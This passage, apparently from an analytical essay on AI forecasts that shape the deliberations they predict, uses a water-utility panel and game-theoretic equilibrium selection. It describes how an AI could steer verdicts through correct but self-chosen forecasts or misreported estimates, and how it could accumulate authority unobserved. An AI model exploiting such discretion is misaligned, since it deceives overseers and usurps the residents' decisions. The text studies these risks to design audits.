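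On the water panel, most of these criteria can't separate the three verdicts. All three satisfy the condition exactly, and the training loss, calibration and test results describe the Predictor, which is the same whichever forecast the Scaffold releases. The estimate of harm can separate them, but the result depends on how the designers define the harmful event. Suppose contaminated water reaches homes in 20% of cases if the AI has to wake the engineer, and in 2% if it shuts the main at once. If the harmful event is contaminated water reaching homes, the Scaffold releases 0.9 and the AI shuts the main. If it is the AI shutting a main against the panel's wishes, the chance of harm is 0.1 at a forecast of 0.9 and zero at the other two, so the Scaffold releases 0.1 or 0.6 and the AI asks.

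In Dworkin's terms, the Scaffold now has a standard, and the strong discretion has passed to whoever defined harm. This is an improvement because people can read the definition and argue about it before any main is contaminated. But an audit can only catch a Scaffold that departs from its criteria, so one that follows bad criteria will pass. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harmful event is a very difficult normative decision for humans, and they don't resolve it.

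The audit also depends on the Predictor's estimate of the curve. An estimate 1.5 points too low would hide the verdicts at 0.6 and 0.9, and the Scaffold would then faithfully apply its criteria to the wrong list. Bengio and colleagues rely on the training to make such deliberate distortions unlikely. They argue that a Predictor would need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, that such Predictors are rare, and that the training doesn't reward them. This argument doesn't cover a single shut main, because one well-placed error would be enough.

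One example shows how far a predictor could steer an outcome using only correct forecasts. A point moves one step left or right at a time, and any announced probability of a step to the right is correct if it lies between a quarter and three quarters. A predictor that favoured position 10 could announce three quarters whenever the point was to the left of 10 and a quarter whenever it was to the right. Starting from 0, the point would reach 10 in 20 steps on average, and every forecast along the way would be correct.

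A Predictor could not do this if it treated alike any futures that are interchangeable under its prior assumptions. Left and right are mirror images in the example, so any pull towards 10 would come with an equal pull towards −10. Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also think it too much to expect a Predictor to have this symmetry while it is still learning, so they require it only of the training process, which must not favour a Predictor for leading to one such future instead of another. A yes and a no from the water panel aren't interchangeable, so the requirement would probably do little to stop a Predictor from favouring one of them.

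### Designers, operators and the starting forecast

Even if the learning system has no choice left, its designers, its operators and whoever supplies the starting forecast can each decide the verdict.

Designers make their choices before they know the questions, so they have limited control over particular verdicts, but they can still build in a general bias. If they have the AI start every search from a forecast of 1 and correct its errors, it will reach the highest self-consistent verdict on any panel whose curve rises. For the deferential panel, that verdict is 0.9. The AI would then get permission wherever a self-consistent yes existed. Designers could also steer forecasts by engineering the Predictor's data or prior assumptions, a problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge but leave outside their analysis.

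The designers' rule always favours a yes, so operators can reverse its effect by rewording the question. If the company asks whether the AI must wake the engineer first, a yes denies permission. Assuming the residents react to the same information in the same way, the self-consistent verdicts become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Starting from 1, the AI reaches 0.9, so the residents insist on the engineer with probability 0.9.

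Operators can also gain discretion by rerunning the AI. If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, an operator who wants a yes can run it up to three times and show the residents only a forecast of 0.9. This works with probability 7/8. The residents react only to the forecast they hear, so it comes true, and nobody can tell from the outcomes that other forecasts were discarded.

The person who supplies the starting forecast needs to do even less to change the verdict. Suppose the AI starts from someone's estimate and repeatedly corrects it. If the estimate is 0.59, the first reaction is 0.588, and the forecasts fall to 0.1. If it is 0.61, the first reaction is 0.611, the forecasts pass two thirds on the fifteenth round, and they end at 0.9. Raising the estimate by two points therefore changes a probable no into a probable yes, and the AI shuts the main instead of asking.

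Nobody is likely to notice a two-point error, because a poll of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about three points. To tell a true blind verdict of 0.59 from one of 0.61 by experiment, the company would need roughly 3,700 panels that had never heard a forecast, even if it accepted the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. With a start of 0.30, the same error wouldn't matter, because 0.30 is far from the boundary at 0.6.

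A pollster who doesn't know where the boundary lies can change the verdict only by accident. Choosing the starting point to steer the verdict requires knowing the residents' reaction function, and the AI is the party most likely to know it. If the AI also estimates the blind verdict, a rule that starts from that verdict gives the AI back some discretion. The AI could report 0.61 when it believed 0.55, and no outcome would contradict the report, because the residents hear a forecast and their blind verdict is never observed. The company could reduce this risk by having someone without access to the reaction function supply the starting point.

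### Measuring discretion

A simple measure of discretion is the largest difference that choosing one self-consistent verdict over another can make to what is at stake. The deferential panel's verdicts differ by 0.8 in probability, but a difference in probability may not affect what is at stake. If a panel's verdicts were 0.1 and 0.5, the AI would ask the engineer either way, so choosing between them would give nobody any power over the main.

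People will also disagree about how to value the stakes. By the company's accounting, the AI can expect 0 if the verdict is 0.1 and 0.7 if it is 0.9. Households might care only whether contaminated water reaches them, which is 18 percentage points more likely if the AI asks. The company's measure is flawed because its values depend on the panel's approval, which the forecast changes. A better measure would be something the verdict can't redefine, such as how many homes get bad water.

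Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a model for such a measure. They define a firm's performative power as how much it can change a population's behaviour through its algorithm, for instance by altering what a platform recommends. To calculate it, one compares what people would do with and without each change the firm could make, and takes the largest average difference.

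If an AI could announce any forecast, it could move the deferential panel's probability of a yes by up to 0.50 from the blind verdict of 0.55, by announcing 0. It could move the wary panel's by up to 0.35, by announcing 1. The AI therefore has considerable power over both panels. But if it must announce a self-consistent forecast, it has no discretion on the wary panel, because there is only one. Performative power includes the influence the AI could have by lying, while the spread between verdicts includes only the influence it could have through self-consistent forecasts.

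In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that monopolies have the most performative power, that personalisation increases it, and that competition and outside options reduce it. For the water company, this suggests reducing discretion by not giving each resident a private forecast and by letting residents consult a second AI, although competition can itself change which verdict emerges. Hardt and colleagues also propose measuring performative power from sudden jumps in how platforms display content. If the AI showed only "likely" for forecasts above 0.5 and "unlikely" for those below, the company could compare panels with forecasts just above and just below 0.5. Those panels would be nearly alike, so a jump in their verdicts would show the effect of the word. This would give only a lower bound on how much the AI could influence verdicts with exact numbers.

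A company also needs to know how often discretion arises and how the AI uses it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measures both for human annotators, along with how they rank the principles. It finds that annotators in two widely used datasets have excessive discretion and frequently use it arbitrarily, by opposing the principles. The water company could count the questions on which different self-consistent verdicts would lead to different actions, and check how often the AI's choice went against the written criteria. If there were 30 such questions out of 200, and the AI broke the criteria on 12 of them, it would have discretion on 15% of the questions and misuse it on 40% of those. These figures would depend on the company's own estimates of the reaction functions, which it should not get from the AI it is checking.

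### If every verdict is acceptable

Perhaps none of this matters much, because each self-consistent verdict is one the deliberators would reach under good conditions, knowing what the AI expects. People can reasonably resolve their conflicting values in many ways, so there may be no single right answer, and a procedure that claims to find one is probably biased toward a particular answer. If the designers trust the panel, they could trust it equally whether its verdict is 0.9 or 0.1.

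This reply works when the verdicts differ only in ways nobody minds, such as which of two identical valves to close first. It assumes too much when the question is about the main. Self-consistency requires only that the residents behave as forecast, not that they consider the arguments well. A panel of language models that tend to agree with one another could sustain several verdicts, all of them poor. The verdicts also contradict each other, since residents who hear 0.1 would probably forbid what residents who hear 0.9 would probably allow. Someone who calls both acceptable is therefore relying on a judgement that neither panel made.

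Acceptable choices can also add up to something unacceptable. Suppose the company asks 20 separate questions about what the AI may do without the engineer, and both answers to each are self-consistent and acceptable. In one of the roughly one million possible combinations of answers, the AI controls every pump and valve and the engineer decides nothing. The residents might accept each step but reject this outcome, and nobody asked them about it. A system that always chose the verdict giving it more authority would reach this outcome without making an inaccurate forecast.

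People may care who chose an outcome even when every possible outcome is tolerable. Residents who would be content with either of two candidates for the water board would still object if the company picked the winner and announced it as their vote. Designers use indirect normativity so that the deliberators, rather than the AI or its makers, decide what the AI should do. If the deliberators would ratify whichever verdict they hear, whoever picks the forecast makes that decision instead.

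## Choosing the most robust verdict

If whoever picks the forecast makes the panel's decision, designers may want a rule that removes that choice. One candidate is to announce the most robust self-consistent verdict, the one that best withstands small errors in the forecast and small changes in the panel. Such a verdict seems to depend less on chance, since the AI never knows the residents' reactions exactly and the panel could easily have had twelve different members.

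On the deferential panel, this rule excludes 0.6 because a forecast of 0.61 moves the residents' verdict away from it. To choose between 0.1 and 0.9, the designers need a measure of robustness, and there are at least four reasonable ones.

### Four measures on the deferential panel

The slope is 0.60 at 0.1 and 0.76 at 0.9, so small errors die out faster near the low verdict. The basin of 0.1 has length 0.6 and the basin of 0.9 has length 0.4, so an AI whose first forecast was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 would end at 0.1 in 60% of cases.

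Designers could also measure how far the whole curve can shift before a verdict disappears. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the curve falls at most 3.6 points below the diagonal, so the low verdict remains as long as the residents become no more than 3.6 points more willing to agree at every forecast. A downward shift of only about 1.5 points eliminates the high verdict, as in the earlier news story example.

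Another test is how long each verdict lasts under constant noise. Suppose a small random error enters every round of forecasting. Corrections pull the forecast back towards its verdict, so it escapes only when a run of errors carries it past 0.6. The total pull that the errors must overcome is the area between the curve and the diagonal on the way to 0.6, which is 0.0115 from the low verdict and 0.0029 from the high one. The average time to escape grows exponentially with this area, so a roughly fourfold difference in area produces a far larger difference in time. If the errors have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the forecast stays near 0.9 for roughly 20,000 rounds on average and near 0.1 for trillions.

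All four measures favour 0.1, so an AI that followed any of them would ask the duty engineer.

The agreement among the four measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them had to agree. The residents' curve is a cubic, and for a cubic the slope, the tolerance for shifts and the resistance to noise all favour the outer verdict farther from the unstable one between them. Here that is the low verdict, at a distance of 0.5 against 0.3 for the high one. Basin length can differ because it also depends on how far each verdict is from 0 or 1. If the low verdict were at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the basins would still have lengths 0.6 and 0.4, but the other three measures would favour 0.9.

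The ranking is also fragile. Imagine that the residents are two points more willing to agree at every forecast than the AI thought. The panel's verdicts are then about 0.16, 0.47 and 0.96, and every measure reverses:

| Measure | Verdict 0.1 | Verdict 0.9 | After the shift: 0.16 | After the shift: 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (lower is more robust) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Basin length | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
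| Largest shift it survives | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Area to overcome | 0.0115 | 0.0029 | 0.0033 | 0.0109 |

A shift of about 1.1 points reverses three of the measures, and 1.6 points reverses basin length as well. Both verdicts remain self-consistent after a shift of that size, but the other one becomes the most robust, so the AI shuts the main instead of asking. The AI has never observed how a panel reacts to most forecasts, so it could easily be wrong by a point or two. A small error can therefore change which verdict the rule picks, even though the rule is meant to protect the company from such errors.

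### Scales and step sizes

A basin's length depends on the scale used for forecasts. If forecasts are given as the odds of a yes, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability, the three verdicts become 0.11, 1.5 and 9. The low basin then runs from 0 to 1.5 and the high one from 1.5 to infinity, so the high verdict looks more robust. Using the odds against a yes would make the low basin the infinite one. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use, both basins are infinitely long, so length can't rank them. Resistance to noise also depends on the scale. If the errors are equally large in log-odds everywhere, the low verdict's advantage falls from about 3.9 to about 3.

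The slope of the reaction at a verdict does not depend on the scale used for forecasts. If a forecast p becomes q = φ(p) on a new scale, the reaction g becomes φ(g(φ⁻¹(q))). By the chain rule, the new slope at the verdict p* is the old slope multiplied and divided by φ′(p*).

Which verdict is most robust depends on how the AI corrects its forecast. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that forecasters who adjust slowly enough reach a stable point, but that for any fixed speed of adjustment their forecasts can become chaotic once their combined influence is large enough, even if there is only one forecaster. For the deferential panel, an AI that moved its forecast by four times its error each round would multiply small errors by −0.6 near 0.1 and by only 0.04 near 0.9, so the high verdict would be more robust by slope. If the AI moved its forecast by six times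 its error, repeated forecasting would no longer settle at 0.1.

The slope at a verdict also describes only how the panel responds to forecasts close to that verdict. Consider a third kind of panel, which treats every forecast up to 0.25 as "unlikely" and then says yes with probability 0.2. For a forecast p between 0.25 and 0.4, the probability of a yes is 2p − 0.3, and above 0.4 it is 0.18 + 0.8p. The self-consistent verdicts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.3 is unstable.

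| Measure | Verdict 0.2 | Verdict 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (lower is more robust) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Basin length | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Largest shift it survives | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Area to overcome | 0.0025 | 0.03 |

An AI that aims at 0.2 and misses by four points returns to 0.2 in a single correction, but if it misses by eleven points on the high side, it ends at 0.9. An AI that aims at 0.9 recovers slowly from a four-point error, but it also recovers from a fifty-point error. Whether robustness is better measured by the speed of recovery or by the size of error the AI can recover from depends on how large its errors usually are. The company would have to decide that before it could say which verdict was robust.

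### Risk dominance

Game theorists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because many games have several equilibria. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between them. *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines it for symmetric games with two players, two actions and two equilibria in which the players do the same thing. An equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action.

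Two residents must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to argue for yes or for no. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | The other argues for yes | The other argues for no |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for yes | 9 | 0 |
| Argue for no | 8 | 7 |

If both residents argue for yes, each gets 9, and a resident who switched alone would get 8. If both argue for no, each gets 7, and a resident who switched alone would get 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and a trusted forecast of either would come true. Yes gives both residents more, so it is payoff dominant. But a resident who thinks the other is equally likely to argue for either side expects 4.5 from arguing for yes and 7.5 from arguing for no, so no is risk dominant. A resident should argue for yes only if the chance that the other will do so is above 7/8.

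Risk dominance is closely related to basin length. If the AI announces the probability that each resident will argue for yes, forecasts below 7/8 lead both to argue for no and forecasts above 7/8 lead both to argue for yes. The objection about scales is weaker here because a resident's expected payoff is linear in the probability, not in the odds. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also describe a graded version, p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if playing their part in it is each player's best choice whenever they think the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In this game "no" is 1/8-dominant and "yes" is only 7/8-dominant.

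Risk dominance depends on payoffs, which a reaction curve doesn't contain. The deferential panel's curve shows how often the residents agree after each forecast, but not whether they follow the forecast because they want a united panel or because they treat it as evidence. Risk dominance makes sense for residents who want to agree with each other. For the others, the designers would have to invent a game before they could apply the rule.

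Attitudes to risk can also change the answer. In the example game, no remains risk dominant if the residents value payoffs by their squares or cubes, as people who like gambling might. If they value payoffs by the fourth power, yes becomes risk dominant, by 6,561 to 6,497. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds a similar switch in large populations that learn by trial and error. The population settles on the equilibrium with the better worst case if its appetite for risk is below a threshold, and on the equilibrium with the higher payoff if it is above. Risk attitudes stop mattering when one equilibrium is "super-dominant", meaning it has the higher payoff when people coordinate and also protects them better when they don't.

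*Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* reports Kim's finding that the risk-dominant strategy wins on every selection criterion when two players have two strategies each, but that the criteria no longer agree when there are more players. A panel of twelve is one of these larger games, so different criteria may select different verdicts.

### Global games

Under risk dominance, a player chooses the action that would be best if the other's choice were a coin toss. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives a reason for this seemingly arbitrary assumption. In a global game, each player gets a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. With two players and two actions, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the inaccuracy shrinks to zero.

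In the example game, let θ be an amount added to the payoff from arguing for yes, perhaps because the contamination is worse than usual. The original game has θ = 0. Whatever the other resident does, arguing for yes is better if θ is above 7, and arguing for no is better if θ is below −1. For values in between, both equilibria exist.

Each resident reads θ with a tiny independent error and has no prior reason to expect one value more than another. So whatever she reads, she thinks the other is equally likely to have read something higher or lower. If she reads just under 7, there is about an even chance that the other read above 7 and will certainly argue for yes. That chance is enough to make her argue for yes too. Residents with slightly lower readings can then count on her, so they also argue for yes, and the same reasoning extends to still lower readings. Similar reasoning starts at −1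 and extends upward, as each resident counts on those with lower readings to argue for no.

The two arguments meet at θ = 3, where θ + 4.5 = 7.5 and a resident who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either way is indifferent. Below 3, everyone argues for no, including in the original game at θ = 0. In a closely related setting, *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) finds that repeated best responses reach this kind of cutoff from any starting point, unlike repeated forecasting on the deferential panel.

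The result doesn't carry over easily to an AI that announces a forecast, because the argument depends on each resident being unsure what the other has read. If the AI tells the whole panel 0.9, every resident knows that the others have the same number, so that uncertainty is gone. An AI could restore it by privately giving residents slightly different forecasts, but it would then be telling most of them something other than its best estimate.

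Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that each player gains more from raising their own action when others raise theirs. A single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but in these larger games it may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed. They give conditions on the payoffs under which the distribution doesn't matter. A panel ranking five responses to contamination may not meet those conditions, and nobody would know the exact distribution of the residents' errors.

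### Selection by rare mistakes

Another approach is to study populations that play the same game repeatedly and occasionally make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed that even very rare mistakes drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last. Peyton Young published a similar analysis the same year.

Suppose 800 people all play the example game with each other and normally choose the best response to what everyone did last time. Once everyone argues for no, nobody has a reason to change. About 700 people would have to argue for yes by mistake at the same time to move the group to yes, but only about 100 opposite mistakes would move it back. If each person errs with a small probability ε, the probability of a move to yes is on the order of ε⁷⁰⁰, and that of a move back is on the order of ε¹⁰⁰. The group therefore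 spends nearly all its time at no, and that share of time approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.

Other models of noisy choice also select the risk-dominant equilibrium when there are two actions. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), players look at a sample of what others do and then choose with some randomness. Under certain conditions this model has only one equilibrium, which converges to the risk-dominant one as the randomness disappears. The uniqueness generally does not extend to games with more actions. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) reports that Young's process need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium in larger games either. It also shows that the type of mistake matters. If groups of players can change course together, the process always selects the equilibrium that gives everyone a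 higher payoff, whenever there is one. A real panel whose members talk over lunch may be closer to this model than to Young's, in which people make mistakes independently.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let mistakes be more common in some situations than in others. They proved that, with suitable mistake rates, the population can end up with any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. So rare mistakes select a single equilibrium only if one assumes something about how often people make them. Bergin and Lipman think different rates are quite natural because, if mistakes are really experiments, people should experiment less when they are already doing well.

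In their example, both players get 8 if they choose the first action and 6 if they choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. When the mistake rate is the same whichever action is more common, a large population settles on the second action. Suppose instead that the mistake rate is ε when most players choose the second action and ε^α when most choose the first. The population then settles on the first action if α is above about 3/2. With ε at 1%, this requires a mistake rate below about 0.1% when most players choose the first action, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

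Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers every such game, but the distortion needed to change the selection varies greatly. For the town of 800, the same calculation gives a threshold of 7 for α. If the mistake rate is 1% among people who mostly argue for no, the rate among people who mostly argue for yes would have to be below one in a hundred trillion. That seems implausible for a real town, so the choice of no is fairly safe there. For the selection to change, the rates must also shrink at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman note that if one rate is always, say, ten times the other, the selection stays the same.

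The deferential panel's high verdict needs a much smaller difference in error size to become the more robust one. The panel's random errors are bell-shaped, so doubling their spread makes large errors far more than twice as likely. If the errors below 0.6 were twice as large as those above, the high verdict would become slightly harder to leave than the low one. Residents who expect a refusal might well vary more in their judgments than residents who expect permission, because they know that contaminated water could reach homes before the engineer is ready to act. The company has no data on this, and an AI that estimated the errors itself could choose the verdict by choosing the estimate.

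### Perturbing beliefs instead

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) raises a more general problem for any method that adds a small doubt to a game and checks which outcome survives. An action is rationalizable if a player could justify it by some chain of reasoning about what other rational players might do. In the example game, both yes and no are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, if the range of possible payoffs and beliefs is rich enough, then for any rationalizable action, some small change in the player's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one.

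For yes, one such change works as follows:

1. Imagine a zealot, who thinks arguing for yes is better whatever anyone else does.
2. A second resident has the ordinary payoffs but is sure that the other is a zealot. She expects a yes, so she argues for yes and gets 9 instead of 8.
3. A third resident is sure that the other is like the second. He also argues for yes.
4. After twenty more steps, a resident knows that the payoffs are ordinary, knows that the other knows it, and so on through about twenty layers. She is almost indistinguishable from someone for whom the ordinary payoffs are common knowledge, but yes is the only action she can justify.

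A chain that starts from someone who always argues for no leads just as surely to no. Global games use a different kind of uncertainty, in which each resident thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than their own, and this also leads to no. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions that survive every small change in beliefs are those that hold for all rationalizable actions. In the example game, no prediction about whether the residents will argue for yes or no meets that standard.

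Penta thinks this test is often too demanding, and points out in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (2013) that the result relies on dropping essentially every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. That criticism seems right for some panels. Twelve residents who have spent a year together may all know that none of them is a zealot, and know that the others know it, so the chain cannot start. The designers would have less confidence in this shared knowledge if the panel were simulated, or if it suspected the AI of having briefed some members separately.

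### Hard to dislodge, or right?

These theories explain which equilibrium people tend to reach without help, but the water company's AI changes the situation by giving residents a forecast. If it tells the two residents in the example game that both will argue for yes, and they trust it, each does best to argue for yes. Without help they would probably have ended at no, but that prediction doesn't apply once they have heard the forecast.

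Robustness might still be evidence that a verdict is right. When researchers repeat an experiment with new participants and get the same result, they have more reason to believe it, and a verdict that many slightly different panels would reach might deserve similar trust. But panels that have all heard the same forecast aren't independent. If a hundred deferential panels all heard a forecast of 0.1, most would refuse, and the company would learn little about contaminated water from their agreement.

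The slope gives a better argument. Where the curve is flat, small differences in the forecast don't change the residents' answer, so something else must be producing it, possibly the arguments. On the deferential panel, the curve is somewhat flatter at the low verdict, which slightly favours that verdict. But a curve can also be flat for worse reasons. On the panel that treats every forecast up to 0.25 as "unlikely", supporters of yes may stop arguing once they think they will lose, and the slope at 0.2 would then be zero because the debate has stopped.

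Bad outcomes can also be the easiest to reach. In the contribution game described earlier, Góis and colleagues prove that repeated retraining for accuracy can lead with high probability to the self-fulfilling forecast with the lowest welfare, even where a better one exists. Suppose twelve players need five contributors, and a coin toss decides the first forecast for each player. Retraining keeps five contributors only if the tosses predict exactly five, which has a 19% chance of happening. Otherwise, contributions stop within two rounds. With the same endowment, cost and risk as in the earlier three-player example, the players end with a total of 10.5 when five contribute and an average total of 6 when nobody does. The outcome with the much larger basin leaves every player worse off on average.

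A robust verdict is also hard to correct. If the residents' refusal at 0.1 rested on a misunderstanding about the pumps, an explanation that made them three points more willing to agree would raise the verdict only to about 0.21, and they would still refuse. The same explanation would raise the high verdict to about 0.99. People who already believe the low verdict is right will count its robustness in its favor, while those who doubt it will see that robustness as the reason the error persists.

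Robustness matters more for a standing rule than for a single urgent decision. If the company wants a standing rule about shutting mains, it benefits from a verdict that one unfavourable news story wouldn't overturn, because engineers and residents will plan around the rule. If it has to decide about a single contaminated main tonight, it gains very little from knowing that the residents would still refuse after their mood had changed.

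## Letting the deliberators rank the verdicts

In the contribution game, the outcome that was easiest to reach left every player worse off, and the players could have said so if asked. The water company already lets its residents decide whether the AI may shut a main. If their deliberation has several self-consistent verdicts, the company could also ask them which is best and have the AI act on that one.

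The main argument for this rule is consistency. If designers choose between verdicts by basin length or by least predicted harm, they bring their own values back into the decision at the last step. Letting the residents rank the verdicts leaves the whole decision to the people whose judgement the AI is meant to follow.

A ranking can also reveal the residents' motives, which the reaction curve doesn't show. Residents who heard a forecast of 0.1 and refused only because a yes seemed hopeless can say they would rather have been on the panel that heard 0.9. An AI that can predict the residents' votes can presumably predict their rankings too.

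### Three panels, three rankings

Suppose that after voting on the main, each of the twelve residents says whether the company should act on the verdict 0.1 or the verdict 0.9. The ranking can omit the unstable verdict at 0.6, because the AI would almost certainly miss it. A panel that heard 0.1, a panel that heard 0.9 and a panel that heard no forecast will have spent the year on different arguments, so they may rank the two verdicts differently.

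Residents have to rank the verdicts after they vote. To do so, they must learn that either forecast would have come true, and learning this before the vote might flatten the curve until only one verdict remained. Even the panel that heard no forecast has to learn about both before it can rank the verdicts.

In the easiest case, every panel prefers the same verdict:

| Panel | Prefer 0.1 | Prefer 0.9 |
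|---|---|---|
| Heard 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Heard nothing | 2 | 10 |
| Heard 0.9 | 1 | 11 |

The AI announces 0.9 and shuts the main, and the residents who hear that forecast approve of the choice by 11 to 1. Rankings like these are plausible if supporters of yes stop arguing when they hear 0.1 but don't change their minds.

Each panel might instead prefer its own verdict:

| Panel | Prefer 0.1 | Prefer 0.9 |
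|---|---|---|
| Heard 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Heard nothing | 5 | 7 |
| Heard 0.9 | 2 | 10 |

Now ten of the twelve residents will approve of whichever forecast the AI announces, so the ranking doesn't rule out either one. An alignment post, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, explains why this kind of approval is weak evidence. In reflective equilibrium, you adjust your principles and your judgements about cases until they fit together. The process stops when your principles no longer give you reason to revise them, and many different end points pass that test. Mistakes can also make it stop too soon. Someone trying to balance the preservation of cultures against individual freedom can make the problem much easier by dropping one of the two values, and they are unlikely to take it up again. Residents who heard 0.9 may likewise have stopped thinking early on about dialysis patients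 who need a continuous supply. They would then approve of 0.9 sincerely, because they no longer consider something that might have troubled them.

The panel that heard no forecast could break the tie, by 7 to 5 in this case, but two residents changing their minds would reverse the result. Adding more panels doesn't obviously help. Suppose the company polled eleven panels that had heard forecasts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each preferred the stable verdict that its forecast leads to. The six panels below 0.6 would choose 0.1, the four above would choose 0.9, and the panel at 0.6 might split. The poll would just measure the basins again, and whoever chose the spacing of the forecasts would influence the result.

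The worst case for the rule is one where each panel prefers the other's verdict:

| Panel | Prefer 0.1 | Prefer 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Heard nothing | 5 | 7 |
| Heard 0.9 | 8 | 4 |

Whichever forecast the AI announces, most of the twelve residents wish it had announced the other. Eight prefer 0.1 after hearing 0.9, and nine prefer 0.9 after hearing 0.1. This could happen if residents spend their year looking for problems with whatever verdict the AI predicts. Those who heard 0.9 would read about automatic shutdowns that went wrong, and those who heard 0.1 would read about towns that drank bad water while someone tried to reach the engineer.

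Tossing a coin doesn't solve this. The AI could choose odds that would leave the residents evenly divided if they knew only the odds, but once it announced either forecast, most of the residents who heard it would want the other.

### When everyone prefers the same outcome

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to the others, as when both residents argue for yes in the example game. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, which favours the safer action. But Harsanyi's new theory in 1995 relied on risk dominance alone.

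One reason to doubt payoff dominance is that people's preferences between outcomes may not reveal what they will do. In the example game, even a resident who plans to argue for no wants the other to argue for yes, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. So if she tells the AI that yes is the better outcome, that is no evidence that she will argue for it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about players who agree on a plan before a game.

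Experiments have also found groups failing to reach the outcome that all their members preferred. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a game for ten rounds, each choosing a number from 1 to 7 in every round without talking. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, and every player does best when that number is 7.

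In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. The shift happened because a player who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1. If the others choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. In a group of 14, that requires each of the other 13 to choose 7 with a probability of about 95%. At 90% each, the chance that they all do is only about 25%.

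A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, tested a game closer to a panel that follows expected opinion. Players earned more the closer they were to the group's median choice and the higher that median was. The experiment compared payoff dominance with security and with precedent from earlier rounds. Precedent was very strong, and groups tended to stay at their first-round median. Repeated forecasting on the deferential panel similarly depends on its starting point.

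How common these failures are outside such games is disputed, and some experimenters consider them the exception. But the failures may be encouraging for the ranking rule. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about what the others would do. A trusted forecast removes that uncertainty, as it does for the two residents in the example game, so an AI that announced 7 could lead the group to an outcome that its members wanted but could not reach by themselves. The forecast has to be very credible, though, because if each player thought that each of the others had a one in ten chance of ignoring it, the group of 14 would fall back to lower numbers and the forecast would be wrong.

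Payoff dominance also often leaves more than one forecast to choose from. In the contribution game with twelve players and a threshold of five, everyone prefers any forecast that names exactly five contributors to the forecast that nobody will contribute. There are 792 ways to name the five. Each contributor ends with 0.7 and everyone else keeps 1, so each player prefers a forecast that names other people. A majority vote between any two of these forecasts is always a tie, because the players named only in the first prefer the second, an equal number named only in the second prefer the first, and everyone else is indifferent.

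### The ranking is another forecast

The AI would normally have to predict the ranking too, and the residents may learn or guess its prediction. Let r be the forecast probability that a panel ranks 0.9 above 0.1, and let h(r) be the actual probability once the panel takes r into account. A self-consistent forecast of the ranking satisfies h(r) = r, the same kind of equation as before.

If the residents are as deferential about rankings as they are about the main, h has the same shape as g, and r can be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The AI can then truthfully tell them either that they will probably prefer the verdict 0.1 or that they will probably prefer 0.9. The company could ask the residents which of these rankings is best, but the AI would have to forecast that answer too. The number of possible panels also grows from three to nine, because each panel could hear 0.1, 0.9 or nothing about the ranking,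 and one more level makes 27.

The regress stops if the residents follow forecasts less closely when they rank than when they vote. If h(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, for example, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, so the residents are more likely than not to prefer 0.9. Weaker influence on the ranking is quite possible, because people who vote with the majority for the sake of unity may feel free to say afterwards which outcome they would have liked. But the company can't assume it, because residents who want to agree about the main may also want to agree about the ranking.

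Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask how someone should act if she is unsure which norms are correct. She may also be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. A theorem gives conditions under which the regress nevertheless leads to exactly one value for each option:

1. She gives weight to a finite number of theories about how to handle uncertainty, and uses the same theories with the same weights at every level.
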